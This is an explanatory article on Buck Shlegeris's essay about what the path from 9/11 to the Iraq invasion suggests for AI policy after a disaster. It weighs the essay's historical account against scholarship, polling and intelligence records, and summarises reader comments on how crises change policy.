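# Buck Shlegeris's "Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy"

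## What does the post argue?

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025) is a short essay by Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He posted it on 10 July 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites used by many people who work on the risks of AI. The essay is about how a disaster involving AI might change government policy. Shlegeris uses as his model the United States' path from the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

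According to Redwood Research's page on him, Shlegeris has a computer science degree from the Australian National University and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with AI risk, before he joined Redwood in mid-2021. His background is not in history or foreign policy, and the essay opens with the caveat that he is not an expert. He had read "a bit" about the war, talked to AIs about it, and talked to one national security professional, who agreed with his analysis and suggested some of the ideas.

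### The story of the war

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, an Islamist network based in Afghanistan, flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and killed almost 3,000 people. Eighteen months later an American-led force invaded Iraq and overthrew its dictator, Saddam Hussein, who had played no part in the attacks. President George W. Bush's administration justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons). The invaders found no active weapons programmes, and the occupation became a long and costly war.

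Shlegeris wants to explain how the September 11 attacks led to a war against a country that had not carried them out. The following summarizes his account without assessing its historical accuracy.

Shlegeris begins with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and its defeat in 1991. Iraq then broke the terms of the ceasefire, for instance by refusing to let inspectors check that it was not developing WMD, and the United States responded with sanctions and occasional bombing. There was reason to suspect Iraq, which had earlier built biological and chemical weapons and had used chemical weapons against Iran and against civilians and rebels. Shlegeris guesses that Iraq turned inspectors away, despite having nothing to hide, because it wanted its regional enemies to stay unsure of what it had and because its leaders gained politically by rejecting inspections they regarded as violations of sovereignty.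 Iraq let the inspectors back in when an invasion looked close, but the United States invaded anyway.

Meanwhile, part of the Republican establishment had settled on regime change in Iraq. This group centred on the Project for the New American Century (PNAC), a think tank that had called for it since 1997. PNAC's members thought Iraq might use WMD against America or its allies, and may also have thought that building new democratic states abroad was good for American security. Shlegeris notes that nation-building had a better reputation then because people associated it with America's experiences in Germany and Japan.

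Bush campaigned for president mostly on domestic matters. He criticised Bill Clinton's foreign interventions, said he opposed nation-building and promised a "humble" foreign policy. In office, his advisers had different priorities. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, whom Shlegeris places in the PNAC or "neoconservative" camp, wanted to use American dominance to spread democracy and topple hostile regimes. Secretary of State Colin Powell and the State Department were cautious, and opposed acting alone in ways that would upset allies. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser and a scholar of the Soviet Union, focused mostly on Russia and China. Many other senior people cared mainly about domestic policy. Factions, in this argument, are groups inside or near a government that share a diagnosis and a preferred policy, and compete with others for influence.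 Before September 2001 no faction dominated the administration, and Shlegeris writes that there is "no way they would have invaded Iraq" at that stage.

Shlegeris calls the September 11 attacks probably the biggest shock since the Second World War. Bush and the country were frightened and wanted revenge, and more massive attacks seemed plausible. Cheney in particular was terrified that terrorists would use WMD to kill on a much larger scale. Shlegeris describes him as someone who "worries a lot about novel extreme threats", and mentions that he took part in exercises rehearsing how the government would keep running through a catastrophe. War games had suggested to Cheney that a smallpox attack on an American city would kill millions.

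Bush kept asking whether Iraq was connected to the September 11 attacks. It wasn't, but it still looked vaguely like a threat, and the people who already wanted to invade it could now make their case more easily. They could argue that in a world of mass-casualty terrorism, a state that sponsors terrorists and is known to make WMD is too dangerous to leave alone.

Iraq was not making weapons of mass destruction, and Shlegeris gives several reasons why so many people believed it was. Inside the administration, he blames confirmation bias and political pressure to argue for the invasion. He thinks people outside it deferred too much to officials whose evidence was partly classified. He suggests more tentatively that the intelligence agencies may have overcorrected after underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and paying too little attention to signs of the 9/11 plot.

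The story ends with the invasion and a bracketed remark that the Americans quickly made "egregious errors", such as firing most of the Iraqi army and government, and that the nation-building might have succeeded otherwise. Shlegeris calls this "not relevant for the main point", which is a little odd because bad execution is one of the lessons he later draws.

### Four takeaways

Shlegeris picks out four features of the Iraq War story as "surprisingly relevant" to AI. The most important concerns factions. The 9/11 attacks made the neoconservatives dominant among several competing groups because the event roughly supported their "basic vibe" that America should make use of its hegemony and that rogue states threaten national security. On Shlegeris's account, it was enough that the attacks made the world feel like the one the neoconservatives had been describing, even though they gave no evidence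 that Iraq in particular was dangerous.

Shlegeris argues that the judgement of elites, including officials, advisers and commentators, drove the response. The American public did not call for an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to advocate one. He describes the idea as "just vaguely related, semi-justifiable, and popular among a particular set of elites." In his account, public fear helped make drastic action possible but did not determine the target.

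The third feature is that officials generalised from the attack they had suffered to worse attacks that had not happened, especially chemical and biological ones. Shlegeris says they showed "some scope sensitivity", meaning that they responded more strongly to threats that could do more harm. He finds this "completely absent" in the reactions to covid and the 1918 Spanish flu, neither of which, in his view, made people comparably afraid of a much worse disease. One person he spoke to attributed this to human psychology, citing evidence that people react very differently to disease than to other kinds of threat.

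Last, the administration executed its response incompetently, with awful consequences, and the war's supporters eventually suffered politically. Shlegeris says the war hurt Hillary Clinton and the Republican establishment, while Barack Obama and Bernie Sanders gained from having opposed it. He is puzzled that this took so long. By the 2004 election it was fairly clear that Iraq had no WMD, and he would have expected John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, to build his campaign on that failure. Kerry took a much softer line, probably in part because he had voted in support of the war.

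For someone who thinks the worst dangers of AI lie ahead, it is mildly encouraging that a government can look past an immediate disaster to a larger one, though the outcome in Iraq is a reason to be less encouraged. Shlegeris does not weigh these two points against each other.

### From Iraq to AI

The essay discusses AI in two bullet points. In the first, Shlegeris says that a non-existential AI catastrophe, "even on the scale of 9/11", might open a policy window for responses that seem extreme and don't directly address what went wrong. A non-existential catastrophe is one that does great harm without ending humanity or permanently crippling it. A policy window is a short period, often after a crisis, when governments can adopt changes that were politically impossible before. In the second, he says that the factions that gain from the catastrophe might make bad policy decisions or "execute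 terribly on them."

The window Shlegeris has in mind is the moment when a proposal could pass. It is easy to confuse with the Overton window, which people who write about AI policy also discuss. The Overton window is the range of policies that people in politics treat as acceptable to propose at a given time. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* uses the term this way when it credits an open letter with bringing slowdowns and pauses in AI development into the Overton window. A proposal can become acceptable in that sense and still have no chance of passing.

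Shlegeris gives the example that an extreme misuse event might empower people who are mostly worried about an intelligence explosion and AI takeover. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI. AI takeover means AI systems seizing control from humans.

The example depends on the difference between misuse and loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda published two months before the essay, lists misuse by "malicious rogue actors" and failure to control powerful AI systems as separate sources of catastrophe. In a case of misuse, the system does something terrible because a person wants it to, whereas in a takeover it acts against what people want. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible form of extreme misuse, warning that the spread of capable AI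 hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help it cripple hospitals and power grids, and thousands of people die. The direct response would be to hunt down the group, harden the grids and restrict who can use such models. None of that has much to do with an intelligence explosion. But people who had warned for years that advanced AI threatened everyone would seem broadly right, and they could argue that if a handful of criminals could do this with today's systems, far stronger systems that nobody controls could do far worse. They might win a ban on using AI to automate AI research, or a halt to the training of larger models. (These policies are illustrations; Shlegeris names none.) In this analogy, the cyberattack corresponds to the September 11 attacks, the people worried about AI takeover to PNAC, and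 the halt in training to the invasion of Iraq.

The example would be harder to judge if the group had released an engineered virus. Shlegeris's remark about covid suggests that people don't generalise from disease the way they do from attacks, and an engineered epidemic would be both a disease and an attack.

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Before September 2001 several factions competed inside the Bush administration, none dominated, and an invasion of Iraq was not in prospect.
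2. The attacks made one faction dominant because they seemed to confirm its general outlook, although Iraq had no part in them.
3. That faction obtained a policy it already favoured, through the judgement of elites and through fear of larger attacks.
4. The administration carried the policy out badly, and the results were awful.
5. The politics of AI resembles the politics of 2001 in the relevant ways: several factions compete, and a disaster could seem to confirm the outlook of one whose preferred policy does not directly address that disaster.
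6. So an AI catastrophe might open a policy window for extreme and indirect responses, and the faction it empowers might choose or act badly.

The fifth step is not in the text, but the conclusion needs it. With it, the argument is sound enough for what it claims, which is very little. One case can show that shocks can work this way but not how often they do, and Shlegeris gives no probability. He writes "might" in both bullet points, and "maybe" and "could" in the example. His aside about pandemics helps show why this caution is needed, since covid killed far more people than the September 11 attacks but, by his account, did not prompt the same kind of generalising.

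Shlegeris makes no recommendations. He does not say that people worried about AI takeover should plan for the aftermath of a disaster, or that governments should commit in advance to responding narrowly. According to an automatically generated summary in the EA Forum comments, he implies that AI governance should "guard against opportunistic or overbroad responses". That is a natural moral to draw, but it goes beyond what he wrote. The summary also describes fear of WMD as leading to "scope-insensitive overreactions", which is nearly the opposite of his third takeaway.

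Shlegeris does not draw a lesson for AI about governments fooling themselves with secret evidence, though the material could support one and a reader could easily take it to be the essay's lesson. He gives the false belief about Iraq's weapons and its causes a full paragraph in the story, but it is not one of his four takeaways, and he returns to it only in the aside about Kerry's campaign. In the two bullet points, he names bad decisions and bad execution as dangers but does not mention mistaken intelligence.

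On one reading, Shlegeris is warning his own side that it could end up in the position of the neoconservatives, with a long-held and sincere fear, a sudden opportunity to act on it, and a policy that goes wrong. The phrase "those factions", in the second bullet point, comes directly after an example whose only faction is the people worried about an intelligence explosion and takeover. Shlegeris is one of them. In *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, his organization, Redwood Research, gives its subject as the risk that powerful AI systems "purposefully act against the interests of their developers and human institutions". The post's description of Cheney as preoccupied with novel extreme threats would also fit many AI safety researchers.

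That reading needs a qualification, because Shlegeris works mainly on takeover but has other large worries about the future. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt released in January 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 per cent. Shlegeris said that takeover did not feel like by far the largest of his uncertainties about the future, and he ranked the question of how humans will decide what to do with that future above it. He explained that Redwood puts more effort into preventing takeover than into his other concerns because they think they can make more progress on it.

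## Does the historical record support the post's account of the war?

Much of Shlegeris's account agrees with what investigators and historians have found, and few analysts think the United States would have invaded Iraq without the September 11 attacks. But historians still disagree about whether a faction took the country to war, which is the claim his argument relies on most.

### Did a faction win?

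Joseph Stieb, a historian at the US Naval War College, sorts twenty years of scholarship into two schools in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). The security school, led by Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, holds that fear drove the decision. On this view, Bush's team made no serious move against Saddam Hussein in its first nine months, but the September 11 attacks made it less willing to accept risk, and Iraq seemed to combine terrorism, WMD and a hostile regime. The hegemony school holds that the attacks gave the administration a pretext, or at least an opportunity, to extend American power. Ahsan Butt calls the invasion a "performative war", meant to restore a reputation for strength, while Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter think the aim was to spread liberal democracy. Stieb thinks that the hegemony school probably has more adherents among scholars, and that the war's architects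 prefer the security school.

Part of the disagreement is about whose accounts to trust. Leffler relies on interviews with insiders, who have an obvious interest in remembering that they acted out of fear rather than ambition. New documents may not resolve the disagreement, since Leffler and Butt read the same letters between Tony Blair and Bush and drew opposite conclusions.

The security school also struggles to explain why officials who mainly feared weapons and terrorists chose Iraq, when North Korea had more advanced weapons programmes and Iran was a more active sponsor of terrorism. If officials mainly wanted hegemony, as the other school holds, it is hard to see why they waited until 2003. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may explain the choice of Iraq and the security school the timing. That combination is close to Shlegeris's account, in which officials had an old preference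 and a new fear.

But his first takeaway also requires the people with the old preference to be a distinct group that gained power over its rivals, and scholars are badly split on that. Frank Harvey argues that the neoconservatives were irrelevant and lost most of the arguments about Iraq before the invasion. Leffler and Michael Mazarr say that neither Bush nor his most senior advisers were neoconservatives. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay call Bush and those advisers "assertive nationalists", who would use force against threats but had little wish to remake other countries. Andrew Flibbert, by contrast, argues that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, and a few allies supplied the ideas that connected Iraq to terrorism, at a time when Rice and Powell seemed sceptical. Flibbert thinks an invasion would not have made sense without those ideas.

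Shlegeris puts Cheney and Rumsfeld in the neoconservative camp, which most of these writers would dispute. Fred Kaplan, in The New York Review of Books, names Wolfowitz and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, as the prominent PNAC figures in the administration. He writes that Cheney and Rumsfeld cared more about American power than about spreading democracy, and that they showed little support for regime change before the attacks despite memos from Libby and Wolfowitz. The distinction between the groups was not absolute, however, since Stieb notes that Rumsfeld had signed open letters in the late 1990s calling for regime change in Iraq.

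Kaplan was reviewing *To Start a War* (2020), for which the journalist Robert Draper interviewed more than three hundred people. Draper told CBS News that Bush's decision to invade was "his and his alone" (*Author Robert Draper on what led the U.S. to war in Iraq*), and he sees no evidence that Cheney talked Bush into it. He found no formal process for weighing whether to invade. In his account, senior aides assumed that Bush had already made up his mind, so they drew up invasion plans and built a public case for war. Surrounded by these preparations, Bush came to feel that he had no choice.

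A faction still played a role, but a smaller one. Late on the evening of 11 September, Wolfowitz asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to look into Iraq's past involvement with terrorism. According to Draper, he pushed Iraq onto the agenda but did not force Bush to go to war.

So the faction thesis needs a reading like Flibbert's. If Leffler is right, the people already in charge changed their minds about what they could tolerate, and no group rose to dominance. That is different from a faction gaining power, even when the resulting policy is the same. The evidence so far seems to show that the attacks made the existing advocates of regime change far more persuasive, but not that the attacks put them in control.

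Support for regime change also extended beyond one faction. PNAC's open letter to President Clinton, which called for "the removal of Saddam Hussein's regime from power", dates from January 1998, slightly later than Shlegeris dates it. The Iraq Liberation Act made regime change official American policy the same year. Stieb argues that a bipartisan "regime change consensus" formed during the 1990s and inclined the foreign policy establishment to see containment as a failure.

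Hardly anyone had proposed an invasion, however. According to Kaplan, even Wolfowitz and Libby had imagined small bands of Iraqi dissidents defeating Saddam's army with the help of American air strikes. The goal of removing Saddam was more widely shared than the post's story of competing factions implies, and the faction that prevailed did not simply get the policy it had always wanted. Removing him had been a rather idle aspiration until the September 11 attacks led to a ground war.

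The post also makes two smaller errors. It says Bush ran for president "in 1999", but he called for a "humble" foreign policy in the debates of 2000. It also names Germany and Japan as America's recent experiences of nation-building. But by 2000 the Clinton administration had intervened in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, and critics had mocked the results as "foreign policy as social work", as Sarah Maxey recounts in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (2025). In 1998 only 29 per cent of Americans rated bringing democracy to other nations a very important goal. Nation-building already had a bad reputation, which is presumably why Bush campaigned against it.

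### What the public already thought

In his second takeaway, Shlegeris gives elites a larger part in the response than the public. Pollsters had been asking Americans about removing Saddam Hussein by force since 1992. The figures below come from Gallup's *Public Support for Invasion of Iraq Holds Steady* (2003) and Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs...* (2023). Gallup asked about sending troops to remove him, changing its wording slightly over the years, while Pew asked about military action to end his rule.

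| Date | Pollster | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Gallup | 70% | 27% |
| February 2001 | Gallup | 52% | 42% |
| November 2001 | Gallup | 74% | 20% |
| January 2002 | Pew | 73% | 16% |
| August 2002 | Gallup | 53% | 41% |
| Late February 2003 | Gallup | 59% | 37% |

A majority of Americans favoured military action against Iraq seven months before the September 11 attacks. Support peaked in November 2001. Gallup noted at the time that the administration had not identified Iraq as a current target, though Bush had just demanded that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. Pew took its January 2002 poll before the State of the Union address in which Bush began to make his case for war. The administration then campaigned for a year, and support ended up lower than it had been before the campaign began. It rose again, to 72 per cent according to Maxey, once the invasion started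 in March 2003.

Officials did not, then, have to talk a reluctant public into war. But the polls showed that people would accept an invasion, not that they were calling for one, and the support was soft. In late February 2003, 47 per cent of Gallup's respondents said they could change their minds, and 40 per cent wanted to invade only if the United Nations approved. In early 2002, large majorities also favoured using force against terrorist groups in other countries, including Somalia and Sudan, neither of which the administration invaded. The public was willing to use force in several places and officials chose Iraq, so the second takeaway holds in a weaker form.

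The administration's campaign may have done more to give people reasons for supporting the war than to increase the number who supported it. In October 2002, 66 per cent of Pew's respondents believed that Saddam had helped the September 11 terrorists. Senior officials had never directly said so, but they had mentioned Iraq and al-Qaeda together often enough to blur the distinction between them.

### The mistake about the weapons

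In September 2002, with the debate about war already under way, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. An estimate of this kind is the most authoritative joint assessment that the American intelligence agencies produce, and according to the committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, they had never written one devoted to Iraq's WMD. (Kaplan says that the White House ordered it, which the committee's account contradicts.)

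In the *Key Judgments* (2002) of their October estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, unless stopped, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They put its stock of chemical agents at 100 to 500 metric tons, while admitting they had "little specific information" about it. Most agencies also believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, citing its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took to be parts for machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It also found no compelling case that Iraq had a full nuclear weapons programme.

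After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which had some 1,750 people, visited 1,200 suspect sites in search of weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer, who wrote the group's main report, presented the results at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2004, published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). He judged that Iraq had kept no stocks of these weapons, that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that its ability to build a nuclear bomb had decayed steadily since the Gulf War. He did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and he thought Iraq could have made mustard agent within months if it had chosen to.

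Shlegeris gives several causes for the error, including the analysts' own mistakes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004, quoted by CNN (2004), found that most of the estimate's main judgements "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reporting. The committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, the CIA had no spies of its own in Iraq, depended on dubious defectors and discarded information that did not fit. In 2005, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb judged the agencies similarly harshly.

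Shlegeris's guess that the agencies had overcorrected for earlier failures looks right. In the *Key Judgments*, the agencies wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort because Iraq hid things so well, and they cited what inspectors had discovered after the Gulf War. Analysts who reason this way treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment rather than as a reason to doubt that the weapons exist.

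The record is less clear on whether politicians pressed analysts for a particular answer. The Senate committee was divided, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the 2004 report as offering no evidence of political influence. Silberman and Robb's commission found none either. Draper's interviews suggest otherwise. Kaplan reports that Draper also obtained a memo in which the head of the team drafting the estimate told an analyst, "WE HAVE TO SAY IRAQ HAS WMD". According to History News Network's *Opening Up New Avenues to Understanding the Path to War in Iraq*, CIA staff told Draper that policymakers welcomed intelligence that helped the case for war and dismissed the rest. CIA veterans have their own reasons to blame politicians, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. Still, Draper's account is compatible with the commission's finding, because analysts who know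 which answer policymakers want don't need to be told to give it.

Public overstatement is the clearest of the three. In August 2002, weeks before the estimate existed, Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. He also said the government knew with "absolute certainty" what the aluminium tubes were for, though its own experts disagreed. The agencies had written "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, but the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped the words "We judge that". Rumsfeld asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study how much anyone really knew and learned that it was hardly anything. According to Draper, he did not pass this on to the president. This supports Shlegeris's point about deference, since outsiders trusted officials who had seen the secret evidence but left out the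 doubts about it.

The mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons seems to have been sincere. Almost everyone in Bush's inner circle held it, and even Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, suspected that Iraq was hiding something. It is less clear how much the belief contributed to the decision to invade. Mazarr thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, ten months before the intelligence estimate. Leffler dates the decision to January 2003, in which case the estimate could have had more influence. The error certainly helped the administration in Congress, where 296 of 435 representatives and 77 of 100 senators voted to authorise force. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later conceded that Congress might not have done so with accurate information.

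The historical record half confirms Shlegeris's explanation of Iraq's behaviour, which is that Iraq wanted its enemies to stay unsure and resented the inspections as a breach of sovereignty. Senator John Warner, opening the Armed Services Committee hearing, said that Saddam had used ambiguity both as a deterrent and to extract concessions. According to Duelfer, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran and that his WMD had kept the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. He also watched Iran's nuclear work closely. His first aim was to escape UN sanctions, which meant giving up the weapons. His second was to keep the ability to rebuild them afterwards, which meant hiding documents and holding on to scientists. A government pursuing both aims looks as if it has weapons even after it has given them up. Some of Saddam's closest advisers did not know whether the weapons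 existed, so foreign analysts had little chance of finding out from them.

### Fear of larger attacks

The third takeaway, that officials generalised from September 11 to much worse attacks, has good support in the security school. Leffler writes that the administration's "risk calculus had changed dramatically". Rice warned that Americans could not wait for a smoking gun that might be "a mushroom cloud". The CIA set up a "Red Cell" to imagine the most frightening scenarios it could, and Kaplan reports that Cheney, Libby and Wolfowitz loved its work. Draper thinks that officials who had failed to imagine September 11 showed "an overreliance on the imagination" over Iraq.

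Cheney's reasoning went further than Shlegeris describes. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Cheney the rule that the government should respond to even a one per cent chance of terrorists getting a weapon of mass destruction as though it were certain. Someone who thinks this way focuses on the size of a harm and largely ignores its likelihood. The smallpox war games that alarmed Cheney fit this pattern. The agencies rated the chance that Iraq had a smallpox weapon as even, and two years later Duelfer still could not say whether Iraq had tried to make one.

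The intelligence agencies did assess how likely Iraq was to attack the United States or arm terrorists. In the *Key Judgments* they wrote that Iraq appeared to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger cause for war, but would probably attempt them if it feared for the regime's survival. They had low confidence in any judgement about whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda, but thought he might do so if desperate. Taken at face value, these assessments imply that an invasion would make the feared attack more likely. Bush nonetheless told the country that Iraq could hand a weapon to terrorists "on any given day".

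"Some scope sensitivity" is a fair but generous description. Officials considered how great the harm could be, but not how likely it was or whether their remedy would make it more likely. Scholars in the hegemony school would add that officials who ranked threats by size would have dealt with North Korea first.

### The occupation and its political cost

The post's account of how the war was carried out is close to the record, though what happened was stranger than simple incompetence. At two meetings a week before the invasion, Bush and his senior advisers agreed unanimously to keep the Iraqi army, apart from Saddam's elite Republican Guard, and to exclude only the top layer of the ruling Baath party from political posts. In mid-May 2003, Paul Bremer, the new head of the occupation authority, arrived in Baghdad and issued one order purging Baathists from political positions and another disbanding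 the army. Most of the officials who had made the original decision first heard of the change on a video link. Bush let it stand, telling Bremer, "You're our man on the ground."

Kaplan calls this the most consequential act of the war after the invasion itself, because it put armed men out of work and removed the people who knew how to run the country. He thinks that without the orders Iraq might have had a somewhat orderly politics and a much less violent insurgency. Shlegeris's view is roughly the same. Nobody has established who overrode the president's decision. Among the earlier errors was Rumsfeld's decision to cut the number of troops in the war plan because he trusted precision weapons. The smaller force could defeat Iraq's army but could not keep order afterwards. The war killed more than 4,400 American military personnel and, by the count of the research group Iraq Body Count, up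 to 208,000 Iraqi civilians.

Besides his own vote for the war, public opinion may have been a reason Kerry went so easy on Bush in 2004. Pew's figures from that November's exit polls, taken only four weeks after Duelfer testified, show that 51 per cent of voters still approved of the decision to invade and 45 per cent disapproved. Calling the war an obvious fraud would have implied that half the electorate had been fooled. By 2005, according to Maxey, 50 per cent of Americans thought the war a mistake, and a majority believed the administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons.

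Opponents of the war did benefit politically, but less broadly than the post implies. Obama used his early opposition against Hillary Clinton in the 2008 primaries, and it plainly helped him. By the general election the financial crisis had become the dominant issue, and only 10 per cent of voters named Iraq as the country's most important issue.

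## What did readers say about the causes of the war and about how crises change policy?

Most readers who commented on Buck Shlegeris's essay accepted its outline of how the September 11 attacks led to the Iraq War. They argued about why the attacks led to that policy rather than another, and a few thought he had missed the real cause. Many wrote from memory and cited little, so their comments are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence.

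### The ideas that are lying around

The LessWrong user JohnofCharleston called the essay's points about factions and elites "entirely correct". He had set out a general theory of how crises change policy in March 2025, in *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*. Friedman, the free-market economist, wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

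JohnofCharleston applies this to Washington. In his experience, policymakers are easier to reach than outsiders usually assume and often agree with you, but then nothing happens. American government has many points at which someone can block a change, so everyone defaults to doing nothing, and busy officials avoid proposals that will fail. He thinks of the Overton window as a set of norms that the policy community enforces on its members. When a crisis surprises that community, it stops enforcing them for a while, and an advocate who predicted the crisis can say "Called it" and hand over a binder of proposals.

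He gives several examples. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's security powers, within about a month of the September 11 attacks and long before anyone had finished investigating them. In 2008 it approved a bank rescue three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the rescue was roughly ten times as large as the one Lehman would have needed. During covid the United States came close to paying a universal basic income for several months.

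These cases show how fast a government can move, but each response dealt fairly directly with its crisis. Only his remaining example, thalidomide, shows the indirect kind of response that interests Shlegeris. Thalidomide, a sedative that American regulators had not approved, caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. The 1962 American drug law that followed is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

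JohnofCharleston believes Friedman's claim at "about 90% strength" and says he struggles to find good counterexamples. One reader pointed to the second Trump administration, which has made many changes that few people thought acceptable, without a crisis. Another mentioned the conservative legal movement and the renewable energy movement, which moved the Overton window slowly and deliberately. A third noted that one can discuss the subject without Friedman's politics, since political scientists such as John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland have long studied "focusing events", which are sudden, visible, harmful events that draw attention to a problem. Under the Iraq essay, a commenter preferred *Crisis and Leviathan*, in which the economist Robert Higgs argues that governments gain powers in emergencies and never give all of them back, which, if true, means the state may grow whichever faction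 wins.

The Iraq war fits the model less well than JohnofCharleston suggests when he calls it one of the best recent examples of a policy from outside the Overton window. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and half the public already favoured sending troops. One commenter asked how fleshed out an idea has to be before it counts as "lying around". In this case many people already shared the goal, but its advocates took up a full-scale invasion as the means only after the September 11 attacks. Until then, even the keenest of them had imagined Iraqi dissidents doing the fighting.

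Another commenter argued that the available ideas already reflect constraints that a crisis doesn't remove. On the face of it, Saudi Arabia was a more logical target than Iraq, since fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi citizens and Osama bin Laden was born there. But nobody had a proposal to invade it, because the United States depended on imported oil and a war there would have wrecked the American economy. The argument seems right, and it puts a useful limit on the model. A shock can make officials stop caring whether a proposal sounds respectable, but it doesn't reduce the economic damage the proposal would do.

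One commenter suggested that PNAC's position got a foothold because it "generalized in one logical step from the events": America had suffered a terrorist attack, and Iraq was a hostile state that might arm terrorists. On this view, a different position equally close to the events could have taken its place. The commenter also saw value in having several arguments for one policy and in being close to power, and guessed that groups in Washington wage "position warfare" in advance so that their idea is ready to win.

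Others doubted the last part. One replied that this can only happen with the most predictable events, and that the big fight comes after a surprise, when everyone claims to have foreseen it. Another said that much of the preparation is social, that people become known as someone to ask, and that being genial and hosting good happy hours is "surprisingly influential". The discussion ended near a compromise, which was that policymakers in a crisis will consider perhaps three options, not ten or a hundred, and that groups constantly compete to be among them. Nobody offered evidence for the number, but if it is roughly right, luck and personal acquaintance matter a good deal, and a faction might never get a hearing even if events seem to confirm its worldview.

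### Who holds office

The longest comment came from someone for whom the war had been a formative political experience. This commenter agreed with Shlegeris's outline but thought the attacks mattered mainly because they gave the White House freedom of action. Congress, the United Nations and the public could all have got in the way, and none was inclined to. The anthrax letters of 2001 and the sniper shootings around Washington in 2002 added to the sense that anyone could be next, and people wanted to trust the president to protect them. (The snipers can't explain the decision itself. They began in October 2002, when the administration had been making its case for months, though Congress voted about a week later.)

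The commenter also pointed out that Congress and the UN Security Council both acted before weapons inspectors returned to Iraq. France had wanted one resolution demanding inspections and a later one deciding on war, but it settled for a single resolution vague enough that the US could say it authorised an invasion and France could say it didn't. When the inspectors found no sign of the alleged weapons programmes, the case for war looked weaker, but the administration already had the authority it needed.

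The commenter thinks Bush used his freedom on Iraq because he was a "big picture" man who liked the story of himself as a wartime leader. The war in Afghanistan was not enough to sustain that story, and Saddam was the obvious next villain. Advocates of regime change had helped to make him so. But some of the officials who pushed for war in 2002 had taken part in the 1991 decision to leave Saddam in power and had not openly campaigned against him since. Cheney, defense secretary in 1991, is the best-known example. The commenter doubts that the administration ever had a focused discussion of whether to invade. Draper's reporting supports this, and according to Kaplan's review in The New York Review of Books, there was no process for deciding how to govern Iraq afterwards either.

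This account would change Shlegeris's argument more than the commenter's friendly tone suggests. In Shlegeris's version, someone trying to predict the response to a disaster should ask which competing faction's outlook the event will seem to confirm. The commenter's version implies that they should instead study the few people who would suddenly be free to act, including what those people believe, how competently they carry things out, and how they are likely to think once they are frightened. That agrees better with the historians who say that the people already in charge changed their minds. It also fits the Trump counterexample, because a president whom nobody restrains doesn't need a crisis to be free to act.

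This explanation is weak because Bush's freedom of action explains why he could invade somewhere, but only a sketch of his character explains why he chose Iraq. A faction that already had a target in mind would explain that choice. On the EA Forum thread under Shlegeris's post, DylanRMatthews thought that sceptics at the time had been too literal in objecting that Iraq had not attacked America, and should have asked which faction in government the attacks had empowered.

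### Oil, and America's other wars

An EA Forum reader called CB thought oil was "a huge factor" that the essay had missed. CB quoted General John Abizaid, a former head of American forces in the Middle East, who said in 2007, "Of course it's about oil; we can't really deny that." CB also cited the Bush family's ties to the oil industry and a former Treasury secretary's claim that plans to invade existed before the attacks. CB argued that oil is unlike other resources because economies, food systems and armies would fail within a week without it.

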